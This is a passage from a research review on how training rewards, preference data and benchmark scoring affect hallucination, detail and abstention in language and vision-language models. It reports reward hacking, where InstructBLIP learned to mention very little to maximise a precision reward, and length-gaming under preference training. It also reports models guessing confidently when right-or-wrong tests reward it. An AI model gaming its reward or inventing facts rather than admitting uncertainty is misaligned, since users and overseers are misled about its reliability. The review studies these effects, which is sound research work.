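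This weakens the case for making LLaVA-1.5 stop sooner. Of the 7.4 mentions that selective supervision removed, CHAIR counted 4.6 as inventions. If 55% of those labels were unjustified, only about 2.1 were real inventions. The share of correct claims among the removed mentions would then be between 58% and 72%, depending on how many of the unjustified labels involved real objects rather than misread words. Removing them would still make sense with a threshold of 0.75, but not 0.5.

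Feng and colleagues also designed a way to write detailed descriptions without letting earlier sentences influence later ones. The model writes many short statements about the picture in parallel, and the method selects statements that are probable and different from one another. The model then combines these into one description, with the picture as input again. On Visual Genome, a collection of densely labeled pictures, they report more detail with little invention. They measured this with their own scores, which use another model, CLIP, to compare parts of the text with parts of the picture. The result therefore depends on how well CLIP can tell a correct detail from a plausible wrong one.

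Detail does not always bring invention. When Yue and colleagues applied selective supervision to another model, MiniGPT-v2, CHAIR fell from 11.1% to 9.8% and recall rose slightly, from 66.3% to 66.6%. A model that pads its descriptions with guesses can drop them without losing correct details. But once it has described everything it sees clearly, its next claim will be less certain, and only better vision can change that.

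### Rewards that count only errors

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, with a score for the finished description as the reward. The choice of score then determines how much the model says.

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, asked a model called InstructBLIP for short and detailed captions. Of the objects it mentioned, 2% to 5% were absent from the image in short captions, depending on the wording of the request, compared with 26% to 27% in detailed ones. For another model, mPLUG-Owl, the rate was about 23% even in short captions and only slightly higher in detailed ones, so asking for brevity doesn't help every model.

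They then trained InstructBLIP on COCO pictures with two different rewards. The first was 1 − CHAIR, which is precision. The second was a joint score that combines precision and recall:

joint score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 0.72 |
| 1 − CHAIR | 93.7% | 20.6% | 0.34 |
| Joint score | 93.2% | 70.2% | 0.80 |

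With the first reward, InstructBLIP learned to mention very little. This is reward hacking, because its score rose while its descriptions became nearly useless. The joint score gave almost the same precision and kept nearly all of the recall.

The difference follows from how each reward changes when a description adds one more object. Suppose a picture contains g objects and a description mentions m, of which t are in the picture. Precision is t/m. Adding an object that has probability p of being present raises expected precision only if p is greater than the current precision, t/m. At 94% precision, adding an object that the model is 90% sure of lowers the expected reward. Dropping any object that is less certain than the average raises expected precision, so it is highest when the description mentions only the most obvious object.

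The joint score can also be written as 2t/(m + g). Adding the same object raises its expected value if

2(t + p) / (m + 1 + g) > 2t / (m + g)

which simplifies to p > t/(m + g), or half the current score. At a joint score of 0.80, the threshold is 0.40. In a picture with ten objects, a description that correctly names one gets full marks for precision but a joint score of only 0.18. A description that names seven correctly and invents one gets 0.88 for precision and 0.78 for the joint score.

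A threshold of 0.40 is lenient because it penalizes an error only two-thirds as much as it rewards a correct object. That would be a poor choice for describing a medical scan. InstructBLIP still reached 93% precision, perhaps because most objects in everyday photographs are either clearly visible or a mere guess. Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary.

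Their reward also checks only whether objects are present. One description they present as an improvement has some zebras "standing on top of each other", and the reward would count the zebras as correct whatever they were doing.

### Rewards for being correct and complete

A reward can cause the same problem even if it isn't designed to count only errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro gave each description by a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL a single mark from 0 to 10. The marks rose quickly during training and the descriptions contained fewer invented details, but they also became much shorter and left out more important facts. The effect was strongest when the judge saw the picture but had no reference description for comparison. On a separate test of how well descriptions report the number of objects, the model's score fell from 44.1 to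 31.1.

The judge may have been worse at noticing omissions without a reference. In a related check, Gemini examined descriptions of 160 pictures with and without a human-written reference description. It found 0.80 missing facts per description with the reference and 0.44 without it. A judge that overlooks many omissions will score short descriptions too highly.

The alternative in *ClaimDiff-RL* has the judge list each difference between the model's description and a reference description, check both against the picture, and record which is wrong and how serious the error is. The reward depends on these separate errors, so developers can choose how heavily to penalize the serious ones. Three settings gave these results on the 160 pictures:

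| Penalties for minor, moderate and serious errors | Inventions per description | Missing facts per description |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from the first setting to the second removes about 2.1 inventions for each additional missing fact, and moving from the second to the third removes about 1.8. The best setting therefore depends, like the stopping threshold, on how harmful an invention is compared with an omission. But Gemini both supplied the reward and counted the errors in the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned what Gemini tends to overlook. Three human experts agreed with 87% of Gemini's individual judgements. Another model, GPT-5.2, agreed with Gemini only moderately on which descriptions had more inventions, and less on which had more missing facts.

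*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small version of Qwen3-VL with two separate rewards. For completeness, a judge model answered questions about the picture using only the description. For correctness, a judge checked individual claims from the description against the picture. The paper compared the two rewards on pictures containing text and on charts. Higher scores are better throughout.

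| Reward | Text: completeness | Text: correctness | Charts: completeness | Charts: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.16 | 82.32 | 71.00 | 64.53 |
| Completeness only | 47.90 | 81.93 | 74.56 | 65.84 |
| Correctness only | 40.45 | 83.55 | 71.60 | 68.11 |
| Both | 55.34 | 83.09 | 75.12 | 66.72 |

Rewarding correctness alone cut completeness by almost ten points on pictures containing text. Tang and colleagues conclude that a description can't be both complete and correct if only one of the two is rewarded, but their results for charts don't support this, since either reward alone improved both scores. The combined reward did best on completeness for both kinds of image, while the correctness reward alone did slightly better on correctness.

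Rewarding a model for both correctness and coverage doesn't always stop it from saying less. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model from the Qwen2.5-VL family with rewards for correct claims, coverage of a reference description, and clear writing. Without a limit on length, the model's descriptions became 38% shorter than before training, possibly because the rewards were added together, so a short description could make up for low coverage by being correct and well written. In contrast, very low recall brings down the whole joint score that Nguyen and colleagues used.

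Ye and colleagues fixed this by rewarding writing quality only when a description was between half and twice as long as the reference. With only a maximum length, the descriptions still came out 39% shorter, but with both limits they were 55% longer than before training, and a score combining correctness and completeness rose from 43.3 to 52.0. This result also counts against the view that more detail always makes a description less accurate overall.

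Removing the reward for writing made descriptions nearly three times as long as the original model's, and they did much worse when judges compared them with other models' descriptions. Ye and colleagues also counted a claim as correct only if a person could point to what it described in the picture. Without this rule, the model described a photograph of three stone blocks as serene and contemplative and as evoking "a sense of calm and tranquility". A checker can hardly mark such statements as false, so they are an easy way to lengthen a description.

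### Readers who cannot check the picture

Blind and low-vision people use these models to read medicine labels, choose clothes and understand pictures online. They often can't compare a description with the picture, so invented or missing details can do more harm. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which visually impaired people differed in whether they preferred coverage or correctness.

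Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether disagreements between descriptions could help these readers find errors. All 15 participants used screen readers and had experience with AI descriptions. Each participant heard descriptions of nine difficult pictures, including blurred photographs and a medicine bottle, and had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, which could be a claim that was probably false, a claim that nobody could verify from the picture, or an opinion.

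For three pictures, participants got a single description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the rest, they got a merged version of the nine that placed conflicting details side by side, as in "a small side table or a nightstand", with a count of how many descriptions supported each. A summary also listed where the models agreed, where they disagreed and what only one of them mentioned.

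| | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported as unreliable, per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Reports of claims that were false or unverifiable | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Mistaken reports | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find, but their accuracy didn't fall. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, 78% of their reports were right with a single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged version. The fall in perceived reliability is harder to interpret. Less trust is appropriate for difficult pictures, but Chen and colleagues didn't include easy ones, for which trust ought to stay high.

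When participants had several descriptions, they gave inconsistency as the reason for about 95% of their reports. Comparing descriptions can't reveal a mistake that all three models make, and their agreement could make such a mistake more convincing.

When participants had only one description, missing detail was their most common reason for doubting it (13 of 24 reports). One participant objected that a description of a medicine left out the dosage and ingredients, which she wanted to know. Another said he would not use a "sketchy" description when a more thorough one was available. These participants could therefore find a model that stops early to avoid errors less reliable than one that invents details, since they can't tell which details are false.

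Participants also distrusted hedged wording. Five of the 24 reports concerned language that sounded speculative, and one participant said it made her wonder whether the description was reliable. This distrust is sensible if a model hedges about everything, because the hedges then don't help readers tell doubtful claims from solid ones. *ClaimDiff-RL* discourages this in training by counting a hedge as an error when the picture clearly supports a definite claim.

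Readers seem to have welcomed doubt more when it came with specific alternatives. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements as their favorite format. The prototype also lets readers choose to hear the support for each claim as a count of descriptions, as a percentage, in words such as "poorly supported", or not at all.

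## Preference training that rewards length

Some of the blind and low-vision participants doubted image descriptions that lacked detail, and preference training can likewise bias a model toward detail.

### From a rater's choice to a longer answer

Raters sometimes prefer longer answers only slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time in a set of question-answering comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more useful information.

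The reward model learns scores, R, that predict these choices:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. A reward model given only which answer was longer would fit these choices best by scoring the longer one ln(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23 higher. A real reward model is given the whole answer, but length is easier to judge than accuracy. The one that Singhal and colleagues trained on these choices predicted only 61.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. If both are roughly normally distributed, the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time, so the reward model favored length much more than the raters did.

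Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. The model may lack the knowledge to make an answer more accurate, but it can add a sentence to almost any answer. Even if length raises the score only slightly, adding sentences is therefore an easy way to raise it.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. The WebGPT preferences came from human raters, the Stack preferences came from votes on a technical question site, and the preferences for RLCD, a set of conversations, came from an automatic method. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each group.

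| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain not due to length rose, but only to 15%.

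The last row comes from a run that replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length / target − 1|, which is highest when an answer is exactly the target length. This reward depends only on length, but it reproduced most or all of the improvement in win rate.

The judges were language models imitating human raters, and any preference they had for length can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Removing the drift penalty from the length-only run also made answers longer but lowered the win rate, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach its target length with more descriptive text.

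They then tried to correct the bias. On WebGPT, strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, rescaling the rewards and removing long answers from training each cut the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The judges preferred the resulting answers to those from normal training 45% to 49% of the time. Much of the extra length had therefore added little. But the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and subtracting a penalty for length from the reward made training fail in two of the three settings.

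Changing the preference data gave mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded examples until the longer answer won half the time at each difference in length. On Stack, the resulting answers were 148 tokens long and beat those from normal training 57% of the time. But on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. Another method added pairs in which the worse answer was for a different question. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation between score and length without reducing accuracy, and the trained model's answers were 40% shorter than after normal training but won 49% of comparisons.

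The reward models had learned little from most examples. Where they were confident, they mostly favored the longer answer, including when the rater had chosen the shorter one. This helps explain why balancing the data didn't always work.

### From longer answers to unsupported claims

None of these experiments checked whether the additional text was true, but Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did in *FLAME*, using Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They first trained the model on 3,200 requests with human answers, then had it rate its own answers for how well they followed instructions. After direct preference optimization on those ratings, the model beat its predecessor in 73% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests with an AI judge.

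Its answers were also longer and contained more errors. The table gives average counts per answer on biographies, on the fact-seeking requests in AlpacaEval, and on a mixed set of knowledge questions called FAVA. The last column is an estimate of how reliable the added claims were, based on the change in the counts.

| | Change in length | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Estimated share of added claims with support |
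|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +22% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 30% |
| Fact-seeking requests | +64% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA | +69% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 87% |

Preference training increased the number of unsupported claims in the biographies, on FAVA and on the fact-seeking requests, but the number added for each supported claim varied widely. In the biographies, the model added more than two unsupported claims for each supported one, so the extra detail was worth having only if an error did less than 0.43 times as much harm as a true claim did good. On FAVA, it was worth having if an error did less than about seven times as much harm as a true claim did good. Average precision per answer fell on only two of the three, from 44.7% to 42.3% on biographies and from 54.4% to 52.9% on FAVA. It rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on the fact-seeking requests.

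A second run from the same starting model is the best evidence that the preferences caused this. Lin and colleagues kept the training method but preferred the answer with the higher share of supported claims. Unsupported claims fell to 23.9 per biography, 19.0 per fact-seeking request and 15.9 per FAVA question. On the last two sets, the answers were still more than 20% longer than the starting model's. So longer answers don't have to bring more errors if the reward favors accuracy.

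Rewarding well-supported detail can also backfire. In a pilot study by Lin and colleagues, giving the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 retrieved documents raised the precision of the biographies it wrote from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained a model to prefer these biographies to ones written without documents. When the trained model wrote from memory, its precision was only 23.5%, and it made 34.9 unsupported claims per biography, up from 23.7 before preference training. It had probably learned to include as much detail as it would with documents to draw on. Even if a rater judges every pair correctly, training could still teach a model to invent facts if the preferred answers contain information it hasn't learned.

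The FLAME method is designed to avoid both problems. For requests that need facts, the first stage of training uses the model's own answers instead of human ones, and the preference stage adds pairs of answers ranked by accuracy. Biographies from the final model averaged 25.9 supported claims, slightly more than with ordinary preference training, and 28.5 unsupported claims, 19% fewer. Lin and colleagues report that the model gave less detail where its knowledge was weak. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, ordinary preference training produced a detailed biography with many mistakes, while FLAME produced a fairly short one.

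Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated the experiment with the same 70-billion-parameter model. Ordinary preference training again lowered precision on biographies, from 53.9% to 51.6%. Precision also fell on FAVA, from 54.7% to 51.5%, and very slightly on the fact-seeking requests, where Lin and colleagues had found a rise. FLAME again had higher precision on biographies, at 54.2%.

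But Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce Lin and colleagues' finding that FLAME is as helpful as ordinary preference training. FLAME's answers won only 37.7% of comparisons, against 51.2% in the original study. The original reward models were not public and the original judge was no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes, which may account for part of the gap. Both studies used a model from 2023 and trained each version once. Their results make it likely that ordinary preference training lowered the precision of Llama 2's biographies, but they can't show how large the effect is in the models of late 2026.

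### Why raters reward detail they cannot check

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how length affects people's confidence in an answer. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

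For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and how much it wrote. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, and values above 10 count as strong evidence. The Bayes factor was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short versus none.

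The longer explanations didn't help participants tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers treat as no real difference. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so it contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

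Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they could disagree with the model, but they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

These participants judged single answers and did not choose between two, so the study doesn't directly measure what raters prefer. Steyvers and colleagues do suggest that training on human preferences could make explanations overly convincing. The stopping rule shows how. Suppose a rater notices a false claim with probability d and otherwise gives it the same credit as a true one. A claim that has probability p of being true then earns an expected

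v − d(1 − p)(v + c)

which is positive when

p > 1 − v / (d(v + c))

If v = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is 0.75 for a rater who notices every false claim, 0.50 for one who notices half of them, and zero for one who notices a quarter. The last rater dislikes errors as much as the first, but a model trained to please that rater should include any claim with some chance of being true.

Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases in which a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, with "not sure" for the least certain answers. In these cases, participants estimated the models' accuracy better and told right answers from wrong ones better than with the models' usual explanations. Participants' own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them the right one.

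### Taking length out of the comparison

One remedy is to estimate how much length contributes to a win and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for the AlpacaEval test, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. They fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

P(win) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + request term)

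The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term represents the difference in quality, and the request term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are one standard deviation longer. The model with longer answers would win about 68% of the original comparisons and 50% of the corrected ones.

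The original test was easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model from November 2023 to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Companies' private models, which often write shorter answers, generally moved up the ranking, and an older GPT-4 rose 20 places. The largest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training, which fits the suspicion that the judge's bias toward longer answers had raised their scores.

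However, length control can remove credit for content that people value. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares GPT-4's answers under different instructions. People preferred its concise answers to its standard ones 10.8% of the time. An AI judge preferred them 16.0% of the time before correcting for length and 35.2% after. People preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the judge before the correction and 54.1% after. The paper attributes much of long answers' advantage to how much information they contain. Comparing answers with references of similar length brought the judge's win rates to within about one percentage point of people's.

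Developers can apply the same idea to a reward model. They fit a curve, f, that predicts the reward, R, from length across many answers, and then train the language model on R − f(length). An answer then gets a positive score only if its reward is higher than usual for its length. A curve works better than a fixed penalty per word if the reward rises quickly with length at first and then levels off. Developers can also train on preference pairs matched for length.

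Whether this also stops rewarding unsupported detail depends on how many errors the raters catch. Suppose the correction takes k points from each claim for the words it uses. The claim is then worth making if

v − d(1 − p)(v + c) > k

For the rater who notices a quarter of false claims, with v = 1 and c = 3, a charge of k = 0.5 raises the threshold for including a claim from zero to 0.5. The model should drop its least certain claims first, even though nobody has checked them. But if the rater notices no errors, d is zero and every claim earns 1 − k, so the model has the same reason to keep or drop a claim whether or not it is likely to be true.

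A correction for length also doesn't stop a model from replacing an honest statement with an invented one of the same length. "Little is known about her childhood" and "She grew up in rural Ohio" each have six words. If a rater finds the second more informative and can't check it, the invented one gets a higher reward. Hedges are at even greater risk of being replaced, because they take up words that could be used for another claim.

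When FLAME was repeated, correcting for length raised FLAME's win rate only from 37.7% to 38.6%, so the judge still favored the less accurate model. That model may have won because it was more helpful in other ways, rather than because of its false claims. Agreement with Chatbot Arena can't settle whether the length-corrected judge rewards accuracy, since Arena users may notice style more readily than factual errors, as Dubois and colleagues warn.

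### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's published aims are stricter about uncertainty than a reward for pleasing raters would be. The first version of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, appeared in 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the spec's default behaviors. Thoroughness and efficiency conflict over length, and neither default specifies a penalty for errors.

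OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that the company retired much of its detailed style guidance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

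Leaving more to judgement makes sense for length, but it makes the training signal more important. If raters can't tell a well-founded detail from an invented one, a model trained on their choices will learn something different from the written aim.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers that give little help in hard cases. The request for 500 words about a little-known judge is a hard case because following the instruction and being truthful about uncertainty both matter. A rater who compares a full page with a short, candid answer may well choose the full page.

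## Test scoring that rewards guessing

A rater may mark an answer down for an invented date, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that invents facts, and that right-or-wrong scoring then keeps it guessing by discouraging developers from teaching it to admit ignorance. They released their paper in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

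### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's and has to have seen it. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday is mentioned only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new statements will give a birthday the model has never seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

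Pretraining teaches a model to imitate the text it is trained on, and text that mentions a birthday usually gives a date. The model therefore gives a date too, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it hasn't seen the birthday. It will get nearly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything it read was true.

The formal theorem covers any set of questions whose answers follow no pattern. Each question c has one correct answer, which chance picks independently of the other questions, and a set of wrong answers, E_c. The training data consist of N questions with responses, and every response is either correct or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of the pretrained model's responses that are wrong satisfies

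error rate ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, covers all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1 / min|E_c|, and measures the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two frequencies differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions.

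The correction for the amount of training data matters more than the simple version of the theorem suggests. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0% with 100 million training examples and at least 7.7% with a million, but no minimum error rate with 10,000.

The proof uses the model as a judge. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1 / min|E_c|, and it is tested on an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's own error rate is at least about twice the judge's. If the judge accepts a false answer, the model produces that answer with a probability above the threshold. If the judge rejects a true answer, the model produces it too rarely, and when δ is small the missing probability must go to other unlikely answers, almost all of them wrong.

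If the data never answer a question, its correct answer might as well be drawn after training ends, so the judge does no better than a coin toss and is wrong on half of these questions. Doubling that gives an error rate equal to the share of questions that the data never answer. This bound is close to the best possible, because a program that memorizes every answer it sees, and otherwise guesses at random or abstains as often as the text does, has an error rate of about sr.

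The theorem applies only to a model fresh from pretraining. Later training can teach the model to abstain more often than its training text does, which makes δ large and removes the guarantee. To rebut the claim that hallucination is inevitable, OpenAI describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it says very little. The same paper cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, who found that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

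A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models store such details badly. Still, the theorem fits the biographies that lost accuracy as they grew longer, since the details added later probably appear in fewer sources.

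### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

On a right-or-wrong test, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, and "I don't know" scores zero, so even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Because a wrong answer loses no points, the stopping threshold is zero. A search engine reduces the number of questions the model has to guess at, but it should still guess when the search finds nothing.

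In a review of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses an AI judge to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a made-up answer.

Results from two of OpenAI's smaller models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

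| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the questions didn't mention the scoring, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy when it was told to guess. The change also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It answered about 62% more of the questions, and the increase in correct answers implies that only about 9% of those extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its original ones. The extra guesses would be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about a tenth of the benefit from a right one.

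### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. OpenAI's researchers propose that tests for models do the same and include the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

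t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, the stopping threshold is t. A test that sets t at 0.75 deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, and setting t to zero gives an ordinary right-or-wrong test. A test can also create the same incentives by giving zero points for wrong answers and t points for abstaining.

If a test subtracts marks for wrong answers without stating the penalty, the model has no basis for deciding how cautious to be. A small penalty then favors models that rarely abstain, a large one favors models that abstain often, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The exact penalty also matters less, because the test measures whether the model can adjust to it.

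The researchers want developers to add these instructions to established tests, including SWE-bench, in which models try to fix software bugs. A separate hallucination test would have less influence, because a model that learned to abstain would score higher on that test but lower on the many others.

The *Nature* version calls a question with stated scoring an "open rubric". Kalai and colleagues used such questions to test four models on SimpleQA, without and with a simple check to reduce errors. In this check, the model answers a question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without and with the check. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

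| | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Subtracting net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. On the ordinary questions, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

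Even without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score by 20 points, GPT-5's by 13, and the other two models' by 7 and 3. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Under penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

Kalai and colleagues report that the check improves scores at every penalty, including zero, but at zero they replaced it with a different method, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The gain of one or two points in accuracy therefore shows only that a second attempt helps a little. Abstaining still lowers accuracy on a test that rewards guessing.

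The experiment also doesn't test the main causal claim. It shows that scoring by accuracy would count against a useful method, not that developers have rejected such methods for this reason. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, which can penalize errors in its own training regardless of what outside tests measure.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could abstain perfectly when a question comes with a stated 3-point penalty for errors, and still guess when a patient asks about a dose. Tests that don't state the scoring rule are closer to ordinary use, and could check whether a model recognizes a serious question without being told. But someone would then have to decide how serious each question is.

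Some tests already measure calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. HLE, the set of very hard questions on which Gemini 3 Flash was so overconfident, is one of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it put its confidence at 0% each time.

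### AA-Omniscience and the cost of an error

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has built a test that does subtract marks for wrong answers. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and models answer them without searching the web. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as no answer.

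The test has three main measures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + unanswered)

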